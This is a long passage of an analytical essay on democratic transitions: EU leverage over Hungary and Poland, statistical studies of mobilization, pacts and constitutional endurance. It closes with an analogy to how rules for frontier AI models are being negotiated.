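Once a country joins, the EU can no longer threaten to refuse it entry, and the treaties contain no procedure for expelling a member. Researchers therefore expected *backsliding*, in which elected officials weaken democratic institutions. In *Why No Backsliding?* (2010), Levitz and Pop-Eleches looked for it using statistics from many countries, expert interviews and opinion surveys, and found at most a slowdown in reform among the new members. They argue that greater dependence on EU aid and trade helped replace the leverage the EU had lost. In *Monitoring, Money and Migrants*, they also found no systematic backsliding in Bulgaria or Romania.

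Their article appeared in the year Orbán won his first two-thirds majority, so it could not cover how he used that majority. A longer study, *Preventing Backsliding in Post-Communist Europe* (Kartal 2016), found a less favorable record on corruption. It followed 27 post-communist countries from 1995 to 2012 and reported that most of those that joined the EU suffered substantial reversals in controlling corruption.

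Meyerrose (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of Democracy Promotion*, argues that international organizations that promote democracy contribute to democratic backsliding. She found that backsliding was more likely in new post-Cold War democracies that belonged to these organizations. Such organizations concentrate on elections and executives and neglect other institutions. Joining also strengthens the ministers who negotiate, and entry requirements leave parties fewer policies to disagree about. Hafner-Burton and Schneider (2023) add that other governments hesitate to criticize a partner because they expect integration to make it more democratic eventually.

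These mechanisms are plausible for the EU, whose applicants had to adopt tens of thousands of pages of existing law. But Estonia went through much the same process as Hungary without a similar decline, so accession cannot explain the difference between them. There is also a selection problem, because only a country that has become fairly democratic can backslide, and such countries are more likely to gain entry.

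### Hungary and Poland after 2010

Orbán replaced Hungary's constitution in 2011. In Poland, the Law and Justice party won power in 2015 and two years later let politicians choose most members of the council that nominates judges. Article 7 of the EU treaty was supposed to deal with governments that threatened the Union's values.

| Tool | Agreement needed | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 7 finding of a clear risk | Four-fifths of member governments | European Parliament started the procedure in 2018; still open | Commission started it in 2017 and ended it in 2024 |
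| Article 7 suspension of voting rights | All other governments must first find a serious and persistent breach | Never used | Never used |
| Suspension of funds to protect the EU budget | A qualified majority of governments | €6.3 billion from December 2022 | Never used |
| Conditions on pandemic recovery money | The Commission must find that the country has met them | 27 main conditions, unmet under Orbán | Main payments blocked until 2024 |

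The guarantee is weakest once a country has joined the EU. Any one member can keep an undemocratic applicant out, but it can also veto sanctions that would take away an undemocratic member's vote. Hungary and Poland promised to use this veto to protect each other.

Suspending funds was more effective because no single ally could block it. In 2023 Orbán's government gave Hungary's National Judicial Council more power, and the Commission released €10.2 billion (Portfolio, *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary*, 2023). The release came the day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to obstruct decisions on Ukraine. The European Parliament sued, and in February 2026 an adviser to the Court of Justice of the EU (2026) concluded that the Commission had not properly explained the release.

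The reform did have some effect. The European Commission's *Country Chapter on the rule of law situation in Hungary* (2026) reports that the council blocked transfers of judges and defended other judges against political attacks. But the share of Hungarians who thought their courts were fairly or very independent fell from 43% in 2022 to 31% in 2026.

Péter Magyar campaigned on recovering the frozen EU money (Euronews, *Hungary says it has met all conditions*, 2026), and his party won 141 of the 199 seats in April. As in Slovakia, EU pressure gave the opposition something to promise, though nobody has shown how many votes this won. Within weeks, Magyar and the Commission agreed on terms for releasing €16.4 billion. The conditions include joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office and tightening the rules on public contracts (Zsiros, *Hungary unlocks €16.4bn in EU funds after Magyar secures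 deal with Brussels*, 2026).

In July parliament amended the constitution again. Wahl (2026) reports in *Hungary* that the amendment removed the president, introduced an age limit that ended the terms of four constitutional judges, and reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority. The last change makes it easier for later governments to undo Orbán's protected laws. But Magyar's party could make all these changes alone, and the opposition boycotted the vote for the new president.

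EU governments lifted the 2022 suspension in October 2026 and released €4.2 billion, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). The Article 7 procedure remained open. In November, seven Hungarian civil society groups welcomed the reforms but called them "far from comprehensive" in HCLU's *Assessment regarding the Article 7 procedure and EU fundamental values* (2026). The European Parliament may end the procedure in early 2027, according to tportal's *Orban otišao, a pada i najteža mjera EU-a protiv Mađarske* (2026).

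Poland received its money sooner but has repaired less. After Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023, the Commission unblocked up to €137 billion based on the new government's plans and first steps. Parliament passed three acts in 2024 to repair the Constitutional Tribunal and the judges' council, but none took effect (Wojcik 2025). President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, had blocked them. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, vetoed another attempt to reform the council in February 2026 (Notes from Poland, *President vetoes bill reforming judicial body at heart of Poland's rule-of-law crisis*, 2026). The government still refuses to recognize the tribunal's rulings.

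Two legal scholars whom Wahl cites, John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, think the Commission released Poland's money too quickly. Waiting would have kept up the pressure, but it would also have punished a reform-minded government for vetoes it could not override. Hungary's new government, unlike Poland's, had a majority large enough to meet the conditions.

### Why Latin America had no equal anchor

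No organization in the Americas offered Latin American countries anything comparable to Community membership. The United States had supported several of the military governments. It later encouraged democracy, but offered no membership that brought access to its labor market and development funds. The Organization of American States had long included dictatorships, and its member governments agreed on a procedure for responding to coups only in 1991, after Argentina, Uruguay, Brazil and Chile had all left military rule.

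Mercosur, the trade bloc that Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay founded in 1991, later came closest to the European model. When Paraguay's army chief defied an order to resign in April 1996, neighboring governments, the United States and the OAS backed the president, and the general stepped down. Mercosur then adopted a rule that only democracies could take part. But it had much less money and trade to withhold than the EU, and its founders were new democracies.

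The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, the region's strongest outside legal body, ruled against the amnesties in Brazil and Uruguay. These rulings made the pacts' guarantees to officers less secure, even as other regional bodies began to discourage coups.

These differences make it risky to compare Spain's pact directly with Brazil's or Uruguay's. If Spain's settlement held better, the prospect of joining the European Community may explain some of the success that scholars credit to Spain's negotiators. Portugal had the same prospect and also stayed democratic, although its old regime ended in a rupture. But democracy has also survived in Argentina, Uruguay, Brazil and Chile since their transitions, so an outside guarantee as strong as Europe's was not necessary. Comparing neighbors, such as Argentina with Uruguay or Portugal with Spain, keeps the outside conditions more alike.

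## Statistics on which transitions produce lasting democracy

Statistical studies cover dozens of transitions, rather than the two or three countries in a comparison between neighbors, and can adjust for differences in income, region and history. They address three separate questions that writers often confuse: whether mass mobilization leads to a transition to democracy, whether the new democracy survives, and how democratic it is.

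Studies of whether dictatorships become democracies can reach different conclusions about protest from studies of whether new democracies last. Suppose protesters demanded democracy in 100 dictatorships and got it in only ten, but all ten new democracies lasted. Protest would have a 10 percent success rate in the first kind of study and a 100 percent success rate in the second.

### Does mobilization help new democracies survive?

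In his 2018 article, Kadivar tested Huntington's claim about mass action on 112 young democracies in 80 countries. He used survival analysis, in which researchers estimate the risk that a democracy will break down in a given year if it has lasted until then. The method can include democracies that still exist, even though their final lifespan is unknown. Small differences in yearly risk compound over time. If new democracies faced a 5% risk of breakdown each year, about 36% would survive for 20 years. Halving the risk would raise that to about 60%.

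Kadivar found that the longer an unarmed mobilization lasted, the more likely the resulting democracy was to survive. He thinks organization explains this. Anger can sustain a protest for a few weeks, but a movement needs local branches, experienced leaders and ways of making decisions to last through years of repression. After the transition, the same organizations can supply the new government with leaders, connect it to ordinary citizens and resist it if it abuses its power.

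South Africa is his case study. The United Democratic Front, founded in 1983, brought together hundreds of civic, student and church groups, and the union federation COSATU followed in 1985. In 1994 COSATU sent 20 of its leaders to parliament as African National Congress candidates but remained free to strike against the new government. The case illustrates the mechanism well, but it cannot separate the effects of mobilization from those of bargaining, because South Africa's leaders also negotiated for about four years and agreed to share power in a coalition government after the first election.

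Long mobilization is not necessary for survival either. Czechoslovakia's mass protests lasted only weeks, and both of its successor states are still democracies.

Markus Bayer, Felix Bethke and Daniel Lambach reached a similar conclusion in 2016 by looking at whether nonviolent resistance had occurred rather than how long it had lasted. They found that democracies survived substantially longer when nonviolent resistance had started the transition than when the transition had begun through violence or from above, as summarized in *Non-violent resistance and the quality of democracy* (Bethke and Pinckney 2019).

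### How democratic are the survivors?

Bethke and Pinckney then asked whether these democracies were also better ones. They studied 101 democracies that replaced dictatorships between 1945 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns had helped start 41 of the transitions and violent campaigns only four, while the other 56 had no resistance campaign. To measure quality, they used an index from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to rate countries' political institutions. The index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, voting rights, and freedom of expression and association.

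A year before the transition, countries with and without nonviolent campaigns both averaged about 0.32. A year after it, countries with such campaigns averaged 0.65, a gain of 0.33, and the others averaged 0.51, a gain of 0.19. The difference in gains was 0.14. Comparing gains removes the effect of any permanent difference between the groups, such as a more democratic political culture. Bethke and Pinckney also matched countries on income, urbanization, past instability, military rule and the number of democracies nearby. The table shows their estimates for the five years after a transition.

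| Aspect of democracy | Extra gain after nonviolent resistance |
|---|---|
| Overall index | 0.14 to 0.20 |
| Freedom of association | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.19 to 0.21 |
| Free and fair elections | Positive, but statistically clear only in years three and four |
| Elected officials | No clear difference |
| Right to vote | No clear difference |

An overall difference of 0.2 is large, roughly the gap between the United States and Nepal in 2017. The pattern makes sense because almost every new democracy lets adults vote, whatever route it took, but governments differ much more in how they treat critics and independent groups. Bethke and Pinckney suggest that people who have organized and spoken out against a dictatorship keep doing so afterward.

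They also argue that pacts can restrict free expression because old rulers want to prevent discussion of past abuses. They contrast Spain's "pact of forgetting" with South Africa's truth commission. But South Africa's transition was also negotiated, and its commission could grant amnesty to people who confessed fully. Poland, another of their examples of nonviolent resistance, held the region's best-known round-table talks. Their statistics therefore compare transitions that involved nonviolent resistance, many of which also involved bargaining, with all the rest, and do not show that mobilization works better than a pact.

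Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman used a different definition in their 2016 book on transitions between 1980 and 2008. They counted a transition as mass-driven only if mobilization had put meaningful pressure on elites to democratize, and otherwise as elite-led. They also suggest that mass-driven transitions lead to a stronger defense of free speech, assembly and association, although Bethke and Pinckney point out that Haggard and Kaufman's data were too general to test this. Haggard and Kaufman's definition is more relevant because a crowd may be present without affecting the outcome. But applying it requires judging why rulers gave way, and historians still disagree about that in Brazil and elsewhere.

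### What protesters do after the dictator leaves

*Promoting Peace and Democracy after Nonviolent Action Campaigns* (Pinckney, 2022) also includes countries where protesters removed a dictator but did not get democracy. It covers 72 transitions that began between 1945 and 2019 after a nonviolent campaign broke the existing regime, usually by forcing its leader out. Only 37 ended in at least an electoral democracy, and five ended in a fully closed dictatorship.

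Pinckney used records of about 1,600 protests, strikes and other events during these transitions to find out what made the difference. Mobilization by workers made democracy more likely. Brazilian unions, for instance, kept up pressure while politicians drafted the 1988 constitution, and they won a constitutional right to strike. Violent events and those with narrow, divisive goals made democracy less likely. Marches and sit-ins were associated with a higher risk of violence, but much of that risk seemed to come from government repression.

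Mobilization can damage a transition, as it did in Thailand. A protest movement helped bring down Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra in 2006, and the country then split into two camps that used mass protest against each other until the army seized power in 2014. Such findings are averages, however, and Portugal's democracy survived a radical mobilization.

Crowds can also demand less democracy. Hellmeier and Bernhard (2022), in *Mass Mobilization and Regime Change*, used expert ratings of the size and frequency of demonstrations for democracy and for autocracy in about 170 countries and territories from 1900 to 2020. Mobilization for democracy was associated with later improvements in democracy and more successful transitions, while mobilization for autocracy was associated with declines and made democratic breakdown more likely. A study that doesn't separate the two kinds of protest will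 mix these effects.

### The evidence for negotiation

Gary Stradiotto and Sujian Guo provide the broadest statistical case for bargaining. In a 2014 book, they sorted democratic transitions since 1900 into four kinds, according to whether the rulers led the change, cooperated with the opposition, collapsed, or lost power through foreign intervention. Democracies that began with cooperation lasted longer and scored higher on a standard index of democracy. But as Bethke and Pinckney note, Stradiotto and Guo did not record whether there had been a resistance campaign. Some of the cooperation may have happened because strikers or marchers had left the rulers little choice.

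Iakovlev (2022), in *Preconditions for pacted transitions from authoritarian rule*, also looked for bargains that failed. He found 45 cases since 1974 in which rulers facing a major crisis held at least one round of talks with the opposition. Democracy followed in 29. In seven, the two sides made a pact but the country did not democratize, and in nine the talks collapsed. Pacts are therefore much less reliable than they look in histories of successful democracies.

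Iakovlev wanted to know which opposition organizations made the difference. He used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions instead of estimating the average effect of each one. For every attempt, he recorded four things:

- whether a trade union took part in the talks
- whether the Catholic Church did
- whether the opposition included an established party
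- whether the regime was a party or military dictatorship, as opposed to a personal one

Four yes-or-no conditions give 16 possible combinations, and his cases fall into 14 of them. He checked how consistently democracy followed each combination, kept the most reliable ones, and removed any condition that made no difference. For example, if democracy follows talks with a union whether or not the Church is present, the Church is not needed to explain those cases.

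This left two routes to a successful pact. One was to include a trade union in the talks. The other was to negotiate with a party or military dictatorship when either the Church or an established opposition party took part, as in Spain, Greece and South Africa. Iakovlev concludes that talks including a union always led to democratization, but his list of cases contains an exception, Sudan in 1985.

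| | Democracy followed | Pact without democracy | Talks collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union took part | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| No union took part | 13 | 6 | 9 |

Iakovlev's explanation addresses the commitment problem. A union can threaten a strike, which hurts the economy and is harder to repress than a march. It can also make believable promises, because it has bargained with the state before and its members usually follow their leaders. Unlike many new parties, it is likely to still exist in five years, when someone may try to break the agreement. Iakovlev found no significant difference in income between countries with and without unions in the talks, so wealth does not easily explain the result. Larger unions were also associated with larger gains in democracy.

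Some of the coding is doubtful. Iakovlev counts Argentina in 1983 as a successful pact that included a union, although the parties had refused the generals' terms and the officers left power without a deal. He also counts Uruguay as a union case, but the officers at the Naval Club negotiated with parties. In Brazil, politicians arranged Neves's victory in the electoral college, and the Workers' Party, which had grown out of Lula's union movement, boycotted the vote. Unions mattered in Uruguay and Brazil, but mostly outside the negotiations.

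The pattern remains despite these doubts. If Argentina is left out and Brazil and Uruguay count as talks without a union, democracy followed in 13 of 14 attempts with a union and 15 of 30 without one. In South Africa, COSATU was powerful but Iakovlev records no union in the talks, which suggests that a union's strength may matter more than whether it takes part.

A larger limitation is that he measured success only three years after each pact, by whether the country's liberal democracy score had risen enough. Peru in 1980 and Mali in 1991 both count as successes, though Peru's president closed Congress with the army's help in 1992 and soldiers overthrew Mali's democracy in 2012. The study is good evidence about which talks produce democracy, but not about how long it lasts.

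### An effect that came and went

Most of these studies assume that mobilization works equally well in every period. Dahl et al. tested that assumption for transitions from 1900 to 2019. They counted a transition when a country's score on V-Dem's 0-to-1 electoral democracy index rose above 0.4. They included protest campaigns that had at least 1,000 participants in a year and explicitly demanded democracy or reforms such as free elections. Because elections and new governments take time, they looked for transitions during each campaign and the following two years. They also adjusted for income, population and how long the dictatorship had lasted.

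Over the whole period, mobilization made a transition more likely, as earlier researchers had found. But a model with a constant effect across all 120 years fitted the data badly, with the sharpest break around 1989. Dahl et al. then let the effect of each factor change over time. Doing this for mobilization improved the model by about 17 points on a scale that penalizes added complexity, while doing it for any other factor improved the model by no more than about five.

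For most of the twentieth century, the estimated effect of mobilization on democratization was close to zero. It became clearly positive in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000, and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero by about 2014. Dahl et al. applied the same method to two other outcomes and found that the earlier protests did have some effect.

| Period | Transition to democracy | Ruler loses power | Coup attempt |
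|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 to about 1980 | No clear effect | More likely | More likely |
| Early 1980s to mid-1990s | More likely | More likely | More likely, but less and less so |
| Mid-1990s to about 2010 | More likely | More likely, but less and less so | No clear effect |
| After about 2014 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

During the Cold War, protests often helped bring down a ruler, but another authoritarian government usually followed. Since the Arab uprisings of 2011, rulers have become better at surviving protests.

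To test whether a few famous cases could have produced this pattern, Dahl et al. randomly reclassified successful campaigns from the peak period as failures. They had to change more than 20 before the peak noticeably flattened. They also reclassified failed campaigns after 2010 as successes, and about ten such changes were enough to weaken the recent decline substantially. The peak is therefore more robust than the decline. The recent estimates also rest on only a few years of data, so there may still be an effect that they are too uncertain to detect.

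The pattern was similar when they counted any rise of more than 0.1 on the democracy index, when they used only nonviolent campaigns, and when they left out one region at a time. The peak remained even without Europe, so the prospect of joining the European Union cannot explain all of it.

Dahl et al. also examined whether changes in the protests, or in the countries where they happened, could explain the rise and fall in their effectiveness. Campaigns shrank on average while they were most effective and grew again after 2010. The social diversity of movements and the share with coordinated leadership did not follow the pattern of effectiveness. Protests in the 2010s took place in richer dictatorships than before, which should have helped. In the 2000s and 2010s, physical repression was lower in countries with protests than in those without, so more violent policing does not explain the decline.

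They think changes in international politics are a more plausible explanation, though they have not tested it. As the Cold War ended, the United States had less reason to protect anticommunist dictators, and Mikhail Gorbachev stopped protecting communist ones. Ruling elites could then see elections as safer than holding on to power. After 2001, Western governments worried more about terrorism and the stability of friendly regimes, and China offered autocrats another source of support. When Egypt's army overthrew an elected president in 2013, the United States avoided calling it a coup.

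Nine of the twelve classic cases, from Argentina to Romania, held their founding elections during the period when mobilization was most effective. The other three, Portugal, Greece and Spain, had held theirs only a few years earlier. Huntington claimed in 1984, just as that period was beginning, that mass action had seldom created lasting democracies. His claim may have described the past fairly well but been a poor guide to the next three decades. The timing also fits Karl's suspicion that the Cold War had made mass movements look more dangerous than they were.

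Dahl et al. did not study whether democracies survive. Mobilization could have become less likely to bring about a transition while still making the resulting democracies more durable. But the democracies studied by Kadivar and by Bethke and Pinckney come largely from the decades around the peak, so the results may not apply equally to democracies founded since 2014.

### Reverse causation and selection

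A weak dictatorship may attract protest and also be about to fall for other reasons, so the approaching transition may encourage mobilization as well as result from it. In Eastern Europe in 1989, the loss of Soviet protection both weakened the rulers and emboldened the crowds. Dahl et al. reply that studies of this problem find that nonviolent campaigns often start in unfavorable conditions. Dahl et al. also see no clear reason why the bias should change over time. This second point is less reassuring than the first, because Soviet policy changed abruptly in the late 1980s.

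Bethke and Pinckney's method controls for permanent differences between countries but not for changes already under way before the transition. If a government relaxes censorship a year or two before it falls, protest becomes easier and free speech may improve further after the transition, even if the protesters contribute little. Bethke and Pinckney acknowledge they cannot rule out such influences.

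Selection may matter even more for the survival studies. If protesters win democracy only in countries with unusually strong unions, churches and civic groups, while reformers inside a regime can introduce it almost anywhere, then democracies born from protest would last longer because they started with stronger organizations, even if the protests themselves added nothing. Kadivar's evidence on the length of mobilization is open to the same objection, because a well-organized society can keep protesting for longer. He argues that the struggle builds the organizations, and in South Africa it clearly built some of them. But the statistics alone cannot show how much of the organizations' strength existed before the protests began.

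How researchers classify cases adds further uncertainty. Campaigns often mix peaceful marches with riots, and Dahl et al. cite work by Christoph Dworschak showing that reclassifying a few campaigns can change conclusions about whether nonviolence works better than violence. Researchers also classify the same country differently. Kadivar uses South Africa as an example of sustained mobilization, while Iakovlev counts its transition as a successful pact.

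### Pacts and organized movements

Because so many transitions involved both pacts and mobilization, a good test would compare four groups of countries: those with a pact and strong mobilization, those with only a pact, those with only strong mobilization, and those with neither. None of these studies makes this comparison. Stradiotto and Guo measured cooperation but not protest, and Bethke and Pinckney did the reverse.

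Iakovlev comes closest, since all his cases involve negotiation and he asks who stood behind the opposition's negotiators. He raises the possibility that pacts succeed mainly because only a strong opposition can get one, in which case the opposition's organizations explain the success better than the bargaining does. His union result, Pinckney's finding about workers and Kadivar's account of long struggles all support the view that organization makes both protest and bargaining more effective. A movement that can both start and end a strike gives rulers a reason to negotiate and some confidence that a deal will hold. Pacts and organized mobilization are therefore often complements, at least in getting a democracy started.

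There is less evidence that the combination makes democracy last. Tunisia had a largely peaceful uprising in 2011 and a powerful union federation, the UGTT, which helped mediate a settlement between Islamists and their opponents in 2013. The country adopted a broadly supported constitution the following year. In July 2021 its elected president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament and began ruling by decree, and the UGTT did not stop him.

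## Statistics on how long founding terms last and who wrote them

A democracy and its founding terms need not end together. Tunisia lost both, its democracy in 2021 and its 2014 constitution a year later, when Saied replaced it with his own. But Chile's 1980 constitution is still in force more than thirty years after the end of the dictatorship that wrote it, and Hungary continued to hold multiparty elections after replacing its 1989 settlement in 2011.

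### Constitutions that dictators left behind

In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, Albertus and Menaldo (2018) argue that departing rulers often write the next regime's rules to protect themselves and their business allies. In 80 of the 122 transitions to democracy they list since 1800 (66%), the new democracy began under a constitution that a dictatorship had adopted. After 1950 the share was 70%.

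Their catalog of ways to favor an old elite includes appointed senators, bans on left-wing parties, immunity from prosecution and high thresholds for amendment, but their statistics use a cruder measure. A democracy counts as "elite-biased" if it uses a constitution that a dictatorship adopted before the transition. It counts as "popular" if it wrote its own constitution, revived an earlier democratic one or was already democratic at independence. The measure depends on who held power when the constitution took effect, not on its provisions.

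Eleven of the twelve classic cases are on the list, which leaves out East Germany.

| Constitution at the transition | Countries |
|---|---|
| Inherited from the dictatorship and still in force in 2006 | Chile, Hungary |
| Inherited, then replaced | Spain (1978), Brazil (1988), Romania (1991), Poland (1992) |
| Inherited, in a state that later split | Czechoslovakia |
| New, or revived from an earlier democracy | Argentina, Greece, Portugal, Uruguay |

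This division has little to do with whether a transition came through a pact or a rupture. Romania, the clearest rupture, counts as elite-biased because it had no new constitution until 1991. Uruguay counts as popular, although its officers negotiated their exit from power. Hungary counts as elite-biased even though its round table had rewritten nearly every important constitutional provision. South Africa, the book's opening example of a democracy that elites designed, is missing, presumably because the definition of democracy requires power to change hands between parties.

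Albertus and Menaldo estimated the effect on redistribution by comparing each country's budgets under different regimes, adjusting for worldwide trends, income and other factors. The figures for total spending run from 1950 to 2006, and the others start in the 1970s.

| Difference, in percentage points of GDP | Elite-biased compared with popular | Elite-biased and never amended, compared with popular | Amended compared with never amended |
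|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | −1.8 | −2.3 | +3.3 |
| Social spending | −0.5 | −1.7 | +3.8 |
| Taxes on income, profits and capital gains | −0.6 | −1.2 | +2.2 |

The estimates for amended constitutions are surprisingly large. Together, they imply that democracies that amended a dictator's constitution spent more on social programs than popular democracies did, by about 2% of GDP (3.8 minus 1.7). Albertus and Menaldo suggest that groups organized enough to overcome the barriers to amendment can then achieve more than they would have by starting with a new constitution. But strong unions and parties might have raised spending anyway, in which case the amendments reflected their strength more than they caused the spending.

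Former rulers also tended to fare better under inherited constitutions. Of 113 dictators who were the last to hold power before a transition, 19 suffered exile, prison or death within a year of losing office. Punishment was 25% less likely where the constitution carried over. The one-year limit is a serious weakness, because many trials come much later. Uruguay's Gregorio Álvarez was sentenced 24 years after he left office. Rulers whose constitutions carried over also lived longer after leaving power. The book reports a difference of about 5%, but its estimate of 0.51 on a logarithmic scale works out to roughly two-thirds.

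By 2006, democratic governments had amended or replaced 50 of the 80 inherited constitutions. Eight democracies had collapsed before changing theirs, and the other 22 constitutions remained as the dictators had left them. Only 12 constitutions had undergone a major amendment that reduced the old elite's advantages. Change became about two and a half times as likely once the former dictator had died. An economic slump or a rapid opening to trade raised the chances further, but only after his death. Albertus and Menaldo reason that his allies then lose a figure to rally around, and that posts created for particular people end when those people die.

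This explanation differs from Fearon and Francois's, in which guarantees fade as the army weakens, and it gets limited support from the classic cases. Brazil and Poland replaced their constitutions, and Chile abolished its appointed senators, while Figueiredo, Jaruzelski and Pinochet were all still alive.

### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 792 national constitutions between 1789 and 2006, of which 192 were still in force. They treat a change as an amendment if politicians followed the existing amendment procedure, and as a replacement if they did not. Constitutions lasted 17 years on average, with a median of 18, and 19% reached 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), gives a median of 19 years. Average lifespans ranged from about 10 years in Africa and 12 in Latin America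 to 32 in Western Europe. The constitutions of Spain, Portugal, Chile and Brazil are all at least 38 years old, which exceeds all of these averages and medians.

Their theory starts with a president or prime minister who wants to do something the constitution forbids, such as run for another term. The leader will amend the constitution if that is easy, and otherwise must either give up or get rid of it. Cardoso obtained an amendment in the 1990s that let Brazilian presidents run for re-election. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela faced hostile legislatures and replaced their countries' constitutions.

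The statistics strongly support this part of the theory. Elkins and colleagues used each constitution's amendment rules to estimate how often politicians would amend it, other things being equal. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Constitutions that let courts review laws also lasted longer, probably because judges can reinterpret an outdated text.

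However, a constitution can stay in force while amendments remove the bargain it contained. Portugal's has been in force since 1976, but amendments long ago removed the soldiers' Council and the ban on selling nationalized companies. An outgoing general who wants to keep his privileges should prefer a constitution that is hard to amend, even though such constitutions tend not to last as long.

Inclusion is harder to measure. Elkins and colleagues call ratification inclusive if it involved a referendum or a publicly elected convention. Constitutions ratified this way tended to last longer in democracies but not in dictatorships, where a referendum means little. They had no direct record of who took part in the drafting, so they used two rough substitutes, whether a foreign power had recently occupied the country and whether the country was becoming more democratic. They found only marginal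 support for the second.

The third predictor is detail. In 2007, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton expected long constitutions to fail sooner because they would be less adaptable, but found that longer ones lasted slightly longer. Two years later, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* listed specificity, along with flexibility and inclusion, as a feature that helps a constitution endure. This revised view is plausible, since a precise rule makes it easier to see when a government has broken it. But it was adjusted to fit the earlier result, so it needs to be tested on new data.

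The United States does not fit any of the three predictors well. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), by the same researchers, compares its constitution to Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who gave up smoking at 117, started again a year later and died at 122.

### Citizens or party leaders?

Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015), in *When Talk Trumps Text*, argue that ordinary citizens need to be included in making a constitution. They studied all 138 new constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. The level of democracy rose after 62 of them, and fell or stayed the same after 70. They divided each process into convening (choosing the drafters and producing a first text), debate, and ratification. At each stage they judged whether leaders had imposed the outcome, citizens had shaped it, or the process was mixed.

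More participation overall was followed by more democracy, and participation at the convening stage mattered most. A final referendum did little to make up for a closed convening stage. When the researchers extended the period to 2014, they counted 77 countries where democracy had risen and 47 where it had not. Three extra years cannot explain so large a shift, so the totals must depend heavily on how one counts cases or measures democracy.

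Gabriel Negretto and Mariano Sánchez-Talanquer disagree, finding that cooperation among several elite groups, each with its own supporters, matters more than direct public involvement. Their 2018 working paper, *Constitutional Change and Democratization*, covers constitutions adopted or put into effect under democracy between 1900 and 2015. Their reasoning resembles the case for proportional representation. A party that must share the drafting, and may soon be in opposition, has reason to limit the executive and protect civil liberties. Spain's seven drafters were in this position in 1978, but Fidesz was not in 2011. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer expect the benefit to be largest in a constitution's early years, when the balance of power among the forces that created it tends to be stable. Like Bethke and Pinckney, they use difference-in-differences, which compares gains in democracy between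 groups of countries.

In *The Veil of Participation* (2021), Alexander Hudson traced public submissions in Brazil, South Africa and Iceland and found that they rarely changed the constitution's text unless parties were weak. Strong parties arrive with their own programs and can make their members vote for those programs. Iceland's drafters ran as individuals in 2010, without party lists, and nearly 10% of the public's proposals altered their draft, mostly in the chapter on rights. But parties still controlled parliament, which never adopted the draft. The 12 million signatures on popular amendments in Brazil are therefore much stronger evidence of how many people took part than of what they changed.

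### Do the findings conflict?

Hudson's result is compatible with that of Eisenstadt and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. People who campaign over a constitution may build organizations that later defend democracy, even if the drafters ignore all their proposals. Neither finding contradicts the evidence on referendums and constitutional lifespan, since a constitution can last a long time without making a country more democratic.

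Eisenstadt and colleagues disagree more directly with Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer, because both teams try to explain the level of democracy. Differences between their samples may account for part of the disagreement. Eisenstadt and colleagues include constitutions that dictators imposed, which score low on participation and are followed by little democracy, whether or not the drafting process is the reason. A sample limited to democracies leaves out most of these cases, so it is less likely to show a link between participation and democracy.

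The two ideas also overlap in practice. Electing an assembly gives citizens a say at the convening stage and usually brings several parties into the assembly. In *Being There Is Half the Battle* (2019), Eisenstadt and Maboudi themselves shifted toward emphasizing the inclusion of groups, arguing that it improved democracy even where few citizens took part, as in Colombia in 1991 and Tunisia in 2014. They note that the three most participatory processes ever held, in Iceland, Egypt and Chile (Michelle Bachelet's attempt in 2016), came to nothing or soon collapsed. Colombia's constitution is still in force, while Tunisia's lasted eight years, which fits the working paper's claim that the benefits of an agreement depend on the balance of forces behind it.

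Datasets of adopted constitutions also omit drafts that failed, including Iceland's and the two that Chileans rejected in 2022 and 2023. In each of the Chilean drafting bodies, one side was too weak to insist on compromise. If researchers could include such failures, participation without agreement among parties would probably look worse.

None of these studies can fully separate the effects of an inclusive process from those of the conditions that made it possible. Where the opposition is strong and parties are used to bargaining, leaders are more likely to share the drafting, and democracy is more likely to do well under almost any text. Difference-in-differences does not solve this problem if the opposition was already gaining strength before the drafting began. The estimates for inherited constitutions have the same problem, because an elite too weak to impose its own text may also be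 too weak to hold down taxes. Spain in 1978 had broad agreement among its parties, well-organized unions and a good prospect of joining the European Community, and any of these could have helped its constitution last.

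## Reasoning by analogy: who is negotiating the terms of AI

Researchers can compare hundreds of constitutions and dozens of transitions, but the arrival of advanced AI is a single case that is still under way. Past transitions can suggest what to look for in the early rules for *frontier models*, the most capable AI systems at any given time, but they cannot show how this case will end. These rules affect who controls the models, who checks them and who gains from them. As in a transition, negotiators are setting the rules while power is shifting, and nobody knows how strong each side will be in a few years.

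### How AI differs from a transition

Chile's opposition needed the junta's consent to amend the constitution in 1989. Citizens of the United States and Europe already have elections and courts, so they can change the rules for AI through ordinary legislation. A bad first agreement on AI should therefore be easier to correct than Chile's constitution was, as long as elections and courts keep working.

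Uruguay's officers wanted protection because they were about to give up power, whereas AI companies and the governments that deal with them expect to keep power or gain more. This reverses the usual commitment problem. With AI, workers and voters have the most reason to worry about broken promises, because they may find it harder to enforce them later.

Spain's party leaders could settle the country's constitution among themselves, but an American agreement does not bind a Chinese laboratory. Each government can cite the other's progress as a reason to demand little of its own companies. No outside organization rewards good behavior with anything comparable to membership in the European Community.

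The balance of power may also keep shifting after a deal. Fearon and Francois thought that a slow, predictable decline in their power need not stop generals from accepting a deal. AI changes much faster than an army's political strength usually does. When US officials met the companies in December 2026 to discuss an agreement signed nine weeks earlier, they also had to discuss the companies' recent discoveries in cryptography.

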